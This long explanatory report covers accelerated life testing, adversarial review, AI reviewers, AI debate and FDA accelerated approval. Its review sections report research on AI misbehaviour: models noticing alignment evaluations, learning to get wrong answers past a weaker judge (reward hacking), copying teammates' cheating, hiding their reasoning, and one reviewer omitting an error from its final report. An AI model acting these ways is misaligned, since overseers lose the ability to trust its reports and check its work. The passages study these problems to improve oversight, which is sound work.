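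The shared test protocols known as ISOS cover storage in the dark, constant light, cycles of light or temperature, and outdoor use. Researchers need several tests because each stress does different damage. Humidity mainly breaks down the crystal, ultraviolet light can damage the electrical contacts, and repeated heating strains the connections. In *Artificial Intelligence for Instability in Inorganic Perovskites*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn that conclusions from one kind of stress may not apply to another. In one caesium-based perovskite, even how the crystal broke down depended on the humidity.

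In *Accelerated aging of all-inorganic, interface-stabilized perovskite solar cells* (2022), Xiaoming Zhao, Yueh-Lin Loo and colleagues at Princeton used tests at several temperatures to predict how long their sealed cells would last at 35°C. At 110°C under constant light, the cells took more than 2,100 hours to lose 20% of their efficiency. The researchers predicted a lifetime of 51,000 hours at 35°C, give or take 7,000. This implies that the cells age about 24 times faster at 110°C than at 35°C, which corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.43 eV.

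The prediction is for constant light at a steady temperature, but real cells go through nights and winters. The 7,000-hour margin doesn't account for the chance that some other process makes the cell fail first.

A solar cell's estimated outdoor lifetime can depend on whether the measure allows for the seasons. *LLM tools in the prediction of the stability of perovskite solar cells* (Frenkel, Zakharov and Katz, 2025) discusses two cells that other researchers monitored outdoors in Berlin from 2021 to 2024. Efficiency dropped sharply in autumn and winter and then recovered. The graph includes reference lines for a loss of 3% a year, to compare with the summers, and 9% a year, to compare with the winters. At those rates, T80 (the time taken to lose 20% of initial efficiency) would be 6.7 years or 2.2 years.

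An indoor test under constant light would miss the seasonal pattern. It could also overestimate degradation, because cells often recover some of their efficiency in the dark. Frenkel and colleagues conclude that researchers don't understand the degradation well enough to extrapolate reliably from accelerated tests. They prefer predictions based on outdoor measurements.

Machine learning can help track what is changing inside a solar cell, but ageing can take the cell outside the conditions the model learned from. In *AI-supported Degradation Study of Carbon-based Perovskite Solar Cells*, Zbinden, Shaji and Tress (2026) kept two cells under constant light for 23 days and used a model trained on simulated cells to estimate properties they couldn't measure directly. After about nine days, the model's estimate of how fast one cell was losing electrical charge at a surface had gone beyond the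 range in the training data. A model that predicts a thirty-year life from young cells is likely to have the same problem.

### Predicting battery life from early cycles

Battery researchers have had more success by instead looking for early signs of how long a cell will last. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues charged and discharged 124 commercial lithium iron phosphate cells until their capacity fell to 80% of the rated value. The cells' lifetimes ranged from 150 to 2,300 cycles, mainly because the researchers used many different fast-charging schedules.

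Capacity was almost no use as an early measure, since after 100 cycles it had typically risen by 0.2%. The researchers instead compared how voltage changed during discharge in cycle 10 and cycle 100, and found that cells with a larger and more uneven shift had shorter lives. A model built on such measurements predicted the lifetimes of cells not used to build it with an average error of 9.1%.

The shift in the voltage curve is a well-tested surrogate, because the researchers ran the cells to the end of their lives. But the cells were all of one type, and the laboratory cycled them continuously at one chamber temperature. A car battery also ages while the car is parked, which is most of the time. Meeker's list of common mistakes in accelerated testing includes ignoring the effect of idle time when a test simply uses a product more often than normal.

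Newer models work better on unfamiliar cells. *Discovery Learning predicts battery cycle life from minimal experiments* (2025) describes a model trained on public data from small cylindrical cells. The model predicted the average lifetime of a manufacturer's large pouch cells with an error of 7.2%, using data from the first 50 cycles of about half the prototypes. The pouch cells differed from the training cells in design and materials, but both were lithium-ion.

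Battery lifetimes remain difficult to predict across larger changes in chemistry. Tan, Hong and colleagues (2025) combined 16 datasets in *BatteryLife*, a benchmark that also includes sodium-ion and zinc-ion cells. The best models' percentage errors were more than twice as large for zinc-ion cells as for lithium-ion ones, even though the models had trained on some zinc-ion cells. If an AI system proposes a new battery chemistry, researchers should therefore run at least some of the new cells to the end of their lives before trusting an early prediction.

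### Testing a material that an AI system proposes

Suppose an AI system designs a roof coating and claims that it will last thirty years at an average of 25°C. The word "stable" in such a proposal needs checking. Zhao and colleagues distinguish whether a material's structure is energetically favoured, how fast it changes under stress, and whether a device made from it keeps working. Models that generate new crystals usually predict only the first of these, which isn't a lifetime. (Whether the compound is really new is a separate question.)

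A reasonable test of the coating would go like this:

1. Define failure in advance, for example as the loss of 20% of the coating's grip on the roof, and make samples from several batches.
2. Test at three or more temperatures. Liley (2015), in *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing*, recommends putting most of the samples at the lowest stress level, which is closest to normal use. Some tests should also combine heat with moisture and ultraviolet light, because separate tests missed the backsheet cracks.
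3. Cut open samples at every temperature, including some that haven't failed. If the damage looks different in the hottest samples, leave them out of the extrapolation and run more tests at lower temperatures.
4. Put samples outdoors on the first day and leave them there, with a written prediction of their condition each year.
5. Publish the predicted lifetime with an interval, the longest test and the temperatures used.

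*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* criticises the shortcut of exposing a few prototypes to one very harsh level of stress and treating their survival as proof of reliability. Such a test can reveal weak points in a design, but it can't show how lifetime changes with stress.

Engineers can also check the thirty-year claim within a year by testing the coating at a lower temperature. If the coating lasts 1,000 hours at 85°C, a life of thirty years at 25°C requires an activation energy of about 0.85 eV, and the coating should last about 5,100 hours at 65°C. If it lasts only 3,800 hours at 65°C, the activation energy is about 0.7 eV and the predicted lifetime at 25°C is 11 years.

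The interval around the 11-year estimate depends on the design of the test. With 20 samples at each of 85°C and 65°C, and individual lifetimes that vary by about 30%, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 19 years. If the engineers replace the 65°C test with one at 45°C, the interval narrows to between 9 and 14 years, but testing takes about two years instead of five months. Even the wider interval excludes 30 years, if the same process causes failure at every temperature.

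These figures describe a typical sample. With the same variation between samples, about one coating in a hundred would fail within five and a half years, and those early failures may matter more to whoever pays for the warranty.

The outdoor samples can reveal a hidden process long before they fail. A coating that loses grip at a steady rate and lasts 11 years should lose about 3.6% of its grip in the first two years. A loss of 10% by then would point to a lifetime of only four years, as in the invented example with process B. The engineers would still need to allow for seasonal changes and for damage that starts slowly and then speeds up.

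Drug developers can't do most of this. They can't speed up ageing in healthy volunteers until all of them die, and people vary far more than coating samples do. In the 18,000-person trial of compound X, about 93% of participants would still be alive after five years, so most of them would provide little information about lifespan. Every coating sample that fails provides a measured lifetime and can be examined under a microscope.

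Many short tests still can't replace long ones. The Grade 91 database that Cipolla and Gabrel analysed contained nearly 18 million hours of testing, or about 2,000 years, but only seven of its 2,195 tests had run for more than 100,000 hours.

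## Adversarial review by people and AI systems

Suppose the file of evidence for compound X now contains mouse replications, tests of the mechanism and a year of blood results from volunteers. Most of the people who have read the file helped to write it, and they would like X to work. In an adversarial review, the organisers give the file to people or AI systems whose task is to find a flaw serious enough to undermine the claim.

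### Running the review

A reasonable procedure for compound X would go like this:

1. Fix the claim. Reviewers attack the testable version, a 15% lower death rate over ten years, and nobody may soften it halfway through.
2. Give every reviewer the same written questions. Did the treated mice eat less? Which results depend on one choice of analysis? How many other compounds did the search consider? Does each cited paper support the sentence that cites it? What harm would the blood tests fail to show?
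3. Hand over the raw data, the code and the log of analyses. Someone who sees only a summary can check little more than whether it contradicts itself.
4. Pay for each flaw that a third person confirms, and pay more for serious ones. Without the confirmation, reviewers could earn money from trivial or mistaken objections.
5. Keep the reviewers apart until they have all submitted their reports.
6. Require written replies to every objection. Written exchanges of this kind led Insilico to withdraw several of its claims about rentosertib and ageing.

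Before the review begins, each side should also write down what would change its mind. X's developers might agree to drop the claim if the treated mice had eaten 10% less than the others. A sceptic might agree to raise their probability that the claim is true from 1% to 5% if X also lengthened the lives of rats. If neither side can name such a result, more argument is unlikely to help.

Choosing the right reviewers seems to matter more than training them. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled randomised trials at medical journals and found that training did not improve reviewers' reports, but adding a statistician improved the final papers.

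### Planting known errors

If a review finds nothing, the file may be sound or the reviewers may have been careless. The organisers can judge which is more likely by planting errors in the file and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Human reviewers often miss major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers spotted between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says the papers were reports of randomised trials, so the task was close to reviewing a claim about a drug.

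An error planted to test reviewers must be detectable and must affect the paper's main claims. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of 713 papers with planted errors, uses errors that undermine key claims and is designed to avoid editing traces that would give them away. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, left the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could find the error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also had every reviewer read a copy without planted errors, which shows how often reviewers object to correct material.

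Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the reviewers catch 7 of 10 planted errors and also find 4 real ones, the file probably contained about 4/0.7, or 5.7, real errors, so one or two are still there. The true number may be higher, because real errors are often harder to spot than planted ones. (The organisers should keep a list of what they planted and restore the file afterwards, or an invented number could end up in someone's investment case.)

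AI reviewers may realise they are taking a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects a test may work harder than usual, so organisers should hide planted errors among routine reviews.

### AI systems as reviewers

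Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a typo or a slightly misquoted figure to percentages that add up to more than 100%. The researchers then tested 12 AI reviewers, including these:

| Reviewer | Instructions | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
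| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Claude Code, here using Claude Opus 4.7, is an AI agent that can run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with programs that check the mathematics and the numbers.

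Claude Code caught many more errors when it was told what to look for. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the astrophysics papers without running any checks and caught 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote its own checking programs and caught 91% of the numerical errors. A short list of four kinds of error to look for produced most of the improvement. In astrophysics, though, 17% to 27% of the single models' objections were clearly wrong with the short list, compared with 3% to 6% with the detailed instructions.

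Some checks have to be compulsory. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which was required to open them, caught 47%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on the literature. A claim about a little-known compound is more like the astrophysics case, because models are less likely to have been trained on the relevant papers.

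Somebody also has to check the objections. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of objections were false alarms, but the leading systems' objections to the mathematics were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning.

These results cover only errors that a reviewer can point to on the page. The researchers did not test whether an AI reviewer notices a missing control group or a badly chosen outcome. They also mostly used AI models to decide which errors a review had caught, and compared those decisions with a person's on only one paper.

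Smaller and older models do much worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system caught 27%, and three others caught between 15% and 21%. The best system sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so the log is worth reading too. Alharbi tested two openly available models on 145 planted errors. They caught 12.1%, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims.

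Alharbi's models were also far too lenient. Human reviewers at a machine-learning conference gave average scores of 3.4 out of 10 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. The models gave every group between 7.0 and 8.1. When they received only the text of a paper, half their reviews described figures they had never seen. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that automated reviews can be coherent yet lenient. An AI reviewer's overall score is therefore of little use, and it is better to ask for specific flaws with the evidence for each.

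Two different reviewers can catch more errors than one. In astrophysics, the errors that Skepthical and Claude Code caught overlapped only weakly (a correlation of 0.27), which implies that together they would catch about 83% of errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical alone. For numerical errors, the overlap was close to chance, and the pair would catch about 98%.

### Debate before a weaker judge

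In an AI debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, because the opponent can point the judge to the weakest step in a long argument. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

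*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested human and AI judges on questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Debate made both kinds of judges much more accurate. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

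Much of the benefit of debate may have come from the debaters' quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions. The judges always did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But when they could see everything the debaters saw, they did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

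Two later experiments had people judge factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with both mainstream and sceptical views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known science and technology, and made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

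| Experiment | Judges | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | AI models | 48% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | People | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, little-known science | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, little-known science | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
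| Carro and colleagues, little-known science | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. A single adviser didn't help people in either of the later experiments, where accuracy went from 61% to 60% and from 51% to 49%.

A judge who is right 58% of the time is still a poor guide to whether compound X works. Judges' confidence helped somewhat in identifying the correct verdicts. Among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but only about 28% of people were that confident.

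*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when debate works on programming and logic problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. One independent critique and a judge who checks it may therefore be enough for many reviews.

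Debaters can also win by using rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that such tricks moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

Training can make a model better at misleading its reviewers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or less fixed this but also prevented some useful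 explanations.

### An attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the work of an attack, so a 64-bit key takes 2⁶⁴ times less work to break than a 128-bit one. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

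PostQuantum.com reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The review had found the attack before anyone deployed HAWK. The two years without an attack had been evidence that HAWK was secure, but that evidence was only as good as the reviewers' ability to find one. Reviews that found nothing are worth repeating when a much stronger reviewer becomes available.

The signature scheme HAWK was also well suited to this kind of review because an attack on it, like a proof, can be confirmed without a trial. A reviewer of compound X might find in an afternoon that someone had miscounted the mice, but could not show that X fails to lengthen human lives.

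### The dispute over aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its developer, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. In the full data, patients on the high dose in one trial, EMERGE, had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial, ENGAGE, had the same design but found no benefit.

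In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the EMERGE trial could count as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten of the eleven who voted said no, and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, under its accelerated approval rules, on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Three committee members resigned in response.

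The committee had never voted on that argument. FDA officials had said at the meeting that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the experts spent the day on the clinical results. The agency then used amyloid as a surrogate in its decision. Review organisers should therefore tell reviewers which argument the decision will rest on, and consult them again if it changes.

Biogen discontinued aducanumab in 2024, saying it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's work. It also ended the confirmatory trial that the FDA had required, so that trial will not establish whether the drug works.

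Trials of later amyloid antibodies partly support each side. In an 18-month trial of about 1,800 people, lecanemab slowed decline by 27%, or 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Donanemab slowed it by 29%, or 0.7 points, in a trial of similar size. Both results suggest the FDA was right to think that clearing amyloid could help. But gantenerumab cleared about as much amyloid as lecanemab, and its two trials found smaller differences of 0.31 and 0.19 points, neither statistically significant. The antibodies can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, which measuring amyloid doesn't detect.

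The committee was judging only whether aducanumab's own trials showed a benefit, and the later drugs don't change that answer. They do make it more likely that aducanumab had some effect. People still dispute whether a difference of half a point is worth the risks and the cost, and amyloid readings can't settle that.

### Blind spots and bad habits

Reviewers often agree because they think alike. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and got similar ideas from all of them. They argue that AI critics mostly reorder the ideas a model has already produced. If none of the 12 models produced the idea that X makes the mice's food taste bad, a panel of all 12 would miss it, but a person who has kept mice might think of it at once.

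Discussion can also make a panel worse. Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each case after a debate. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. For people, discussion after the debate added nothing, but the share of correct group verdicts, counted from judges' separate votes, rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

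Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) gives another reason to keep AI reviewers apart. It describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. If reviewing works the same way, one AI reviewer that approves a file without opening the data could lead the others to do the same.

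An AI reviewer's visible reasoning, which it writes out before its answer, won't reliably reveal such shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. A model might therefore approve the file for a reason that doesn't appear in its visible reasoning. The institute adds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so it is still worth reading. A record of which files the reviewer opened and which programs it ran is a useful second check. This kind of record revealed that Claude Code had never opened a cited paper.

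### The missing ten years

Even a perfect review can't supply an observation that nobody has made. Suppose that half of all false claims like the one about compound X contain a flaw that a reviewer could find in the file, and that the other half are well argued and carefully documented. If true claims always pass, a perfect reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the claim's probability from 2% to 3.9%. Approval from a reviewer who catches 83% of these flaws raises it to 3.4%, and approval from one who catches 29%, about the rate in the *BMJ* study, raises it to 2.3%.

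More rounds of argument don't raise this limit, which also applies to AI research systems that review their own work. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run a full cycle of research by themselves. None of those based on language models had been shown to check its results against an outside measurement during the cycle.

Reviewers can still help get the missing evidence sooner. If a sceptic suspects that X weakens the immune system, the organisers can ask both sides to predict the number of serious infections in the 2,000-person trial due by the end of 2031.

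## Combining the evidence and deciding how far to commit

Suppose compound X has passed every check so far. Three new laboratories confirmed that it makes mice live longer, and a fourth found the same in rats. X blocked its target in volunteers, their blood protein levels improved, and reviewers found no serious flaw in the file. Bayes' rule combines these results into one probability. The likelihood ratios below are guesses to illustrate the method.

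| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for similar claims | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Replication | 3 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Mechanism | 2.5 | 7.5 to 49 | 13% |
| Surrogate | 2 | 15 to 49 | 23% |
| Surviving review | 1.5 | 22.5 to 49 | 31% |

The ratio for replication is higher than the 2 calculated earlier for a single mouse replication, because X also worked in rats. The ratio for review is 1.5 if half of all false claims contain a flaw and reviewers catch two thirds of those flaws. Even after four good results, the claim that X cuts deaths by 15% is more likely false than true.

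### When two results share their data

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what its result adds to the earlier results. Suppose the laboratory measured both the target's activity and the surrogate protein in the same blood samples, but stored the placebo group's samples for longer. The difference in storage time could make both measurements wrongly favour X.

Suppose 75% of true claims pass the mechanism test and 80% pass the surrogate test, so 60% pass both. Of false claims, 30% pass the mechanism test and 40% pass the surrogate test. If the two tests were unrelated, 12% of false claims would pass both, and the combined ratio would be 60/12, or 5. But if two thirds of the false claims that pass the mechanism test also pass the surrogate test, 20% pass both and the ratio is 3. Using 3 gives odds of 13.5 to 49, or a probability of about 22%.

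The other results may overlap too. Someone who thought all four depended on the same evidence should count only the strongest and stop at 6%. Reviewers can look for overlap by listing the samples, laboratories and software behind each result, then looking for any single mistake that would invalidate more than one.

### Which test to run next

Doubling any one of the ratios would raise the 22% to 36%, and halving it would lower it to 12%. The starting probability matters just as much. With the same evidence, someone who started at 0.5% would be at 6%, and someone who started at 4% would be at 36%. More tests of X can't settle which starting probability is right, because it comes from the record of other drugs.

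The next test should therefore be one whose result could change the probability a lot. Each test in this table starts from a probability of 22%, and the figures are again illustrative.

| Further test | Passes if the claim is true | Passes if it is false | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another mouse lifespan experiment | 95% | 80% | 25% | 6% |
| Genetic study of X's target and survival | 50% | 25% | 36% | 16% |
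| Three-year trial of 2,000 people | 90% | 50% | 33% | 5% |
| Outcome trial of 18,000 people | 80% | 5% | 82% | 5% |

Another mouse experiment would probably succeed whether or not the claim about people is true, so it would add little evidence. The genetic study should come first because it is cheap, since large health studies already hold genetic data and death records for hundreds of thousands of people. The 2,000-person trial is better at ruling X out than at supporting it.

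The outcome trial is the most valuable test because only it could make the claim probable. A useless drug would pass it about 2.5% of the time. The table uses 5% because the claim is also false if the drug has a real benefit below the 10% threshold, and such a drug would pass more often.

### Why 22% can justify a trial but not general use

Waiting for the outcome trial does harm if the claim is true. Suppose 10 million people in their sixties would take X, and the trial needs two years to enrol volunteers and five to follow them. At the usual 1.5% yearly mortality, about 143,000 people would die during those seven years who would have survived them with X. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody could identify which people X would have saved.

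Using X at once can do harm if the claim is false. Suppose one false claim in nine involves a drug as harmful as torcetrapib, which raised deaths by 58%, and the drugs in the other eight have no effect. A false claim would then cause, on average, about one extra death per thousand people a year, or 63,000 over the seven years.

At a probability of 22%, the expected loss from waiting is 22% of 143,000, or about 31,000 deaths. The expected loss from general use is 78% of 63,000, or about 49,000 deaths, so waiting is better. The two losses are equal at a probability of about 31%, so anyone who had counted the blood samples twice would have thought general use was about as good as waiting.

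The 31% break-even point depends heavily on the guess about harm. If false claims caused twice as many deaths as assumed, it would be 47%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of X, which would be $10 billion a year at $1,000 per person.

A trial exposes far fewer people than general use. If X has a 22% chance of working, giving it to 9,000 volunteers for five years would, on average, cause about 13 more deaths than it prevented, and fewer if the trial's monitors stopped it at the first clear sign of harm. There is a 17% chance that the trial correctly finds that X works, in which case general use would prevent about 22,500 deaths a year among the 10 million. Judging by osteoporosis trials, the trial might cost around $1 billion, a tenth of the cost of one year's general use.

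### Stages of commitment

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | What people can undo | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | A testable claim and a plausible reason to try it | Nearly everything except the money | Mice in three laboratories gain less than 5% in lifespan on average |
| Small trial, 2,000 people | Replication, and proof that a safe dose reaches the target | Volunteers can stop taking X, though some side effects may last | More serious infections or hospital admissions on X than on placebo |
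| Outcome trial, 18,000 people | A probability of about 20%, and no sign of serious harm | Volunteers can stop, but the money is gone | Clearly more deaths on X, or almost no remaining chance of showing a 10% cut |
| Conditional use with follow-up | A fully enrolled outcome trial, with interim results that make the claim more likely true than false | Very little, once patients and a company's income depend on X | The trial fails, or misses a deadline set before approval |

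Whoever pays for a stage of testing should write down its stopping rule before it begins, because people who have spent years on a claim will find reasons to carry on.

At 22%, compound X is ready for an outcome trial but not for conditional use. The organisers could treat the first 2,000 volunteers as the small trial, then enrol the other 16,000 only if those volunteers show no excess of serious illness.

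### How often accelerated approval was right

The FDA has allowed a form of conditional use since 1992, when it created accelerated approval in response to the HIV crisis. The programme covers serious conditions with few treatments, so X would be a poor fit. But the programme's record shows what happens when a regulator approves drugs based on a surrogate endpoint and asks for the outcome trial later.

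If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to full approval. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) compares several counts of how often this happens. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) give two more recent counts. A drug can have several approvals, one for each use.

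| Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2021 (278) | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 (167) | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Cancer, 2012–2020 (90) | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 (46) | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Conversion doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better, because the FDA sometimes accepts another surrogate as confirmation. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports that 43% of the 46 approvals in the last row had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* reports that another 41% had improved neither survival nor quality of life, and the rest had no results yet. Of the 51 approvals that Naci and colleagues counted as converted, 25 had evidence of longer survival.

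Among cancer drug approvals with results, 20 of 39 in one group showed improved survival or quality of life, and 27 of 57 in the other showed improved survival. The FDA's phrase "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" has therefore meant roughly an even chance in cancer. These figures may slightly understate the drugs' benefits, because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides some of its effect on survival.

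Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose early trials showed little clinical benefit had 4.6 times the odds of having their approval withdrawn, while drugs aimed at a specific genetic change had about a quarter of the odds. Neither finding favours Compound X, because its claimed effect is modest and ageing has no single known cause.

### Late trials and the 2022 law

Companies have less reason to finish confirmatory trials quickly once they can sell a drug. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 government report on 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had missed their original completion dates. The lymphoma drug Folotyn won accelerated approval in 2009, before its confirmatory trials had begun. Enrolment then became difficult because doctors could prescribe the drug outside a trial. The current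 trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

After the dispute over aducanumab, Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and can withdraw an approval through a faster procedure. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. Under draft guidance from January 2025, an "underway" trial must generally have started enrolling, have a realistic completion date and be making progress towards it (summarised in Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, 2025).

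Withdrawals have become more common and, in at least one disputed case, faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. Many of these came before the new law, so the law can't explain the whole increase. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 30 months after the FDA proposed to withdraw it. The myeloma drug Pepaxto took seven months under the new procedure.

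The FDA still makes exceptions. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In its confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The FDA nevertheless gave Elevidys full approval for patients who can walk, citing improvements on secondary measures, and accelerated approval for those who can't. Several patients then died of liver failure. In January 2026 the agency removed the approval for patients who can't walk, according to IntuitionLabs.

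Two cancer drugs also lost approvals in 2026. Xpovio lost its approval for a type of lymphoma in April because its trial had not confirmed a benefit. Tazverik lost both its approved uses in June, after a confirmatory trial found that more patients on it developed a second cancer of the blood. The programme continues, with 12 new approvals in 2025 by early December, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

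### Was it worth it?

Defenders of accelerated approval expect some drugs to fail and judge the programme by its total effect. Jeff Allen of the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research calls it "quite a successful program" in Precision Medicine Online's *With new authorities FDA continuing to balance access uncertainty*. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient. The programme also gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one type of leukaemia.

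Critics point to the number of patients who did not benefit. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, note that 21 of 25 accelerated cancer approvals between 2009 and 2014 relied on a surrogate that nobody had tested at trial level. They would allow approval on a surrogate only after the outcome trial has finished enrolling, and only for well-validated surrogates or for rare or dire diseases with few treatments.

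The most detailed accounting, by Naci and colleagues, partly supports each side. They modelled early access for about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and estimate that it added 76,164 years of life and cost $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, supplied 68% of the benefit. The breast cancer drugs cost $7.4 billion and gave 31,245 patients an average of 19 extra days.

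A regulator that had refused all 90 approvals until the outcome trials finished would have avoided most of the waste but lost those three drugs' early benefit. Since nobody could be sure in advance which three would matter most, the best remedy is to get trial results sooner. In the same model, capping early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, cuts the cost to about $179,000 per year of life gained.

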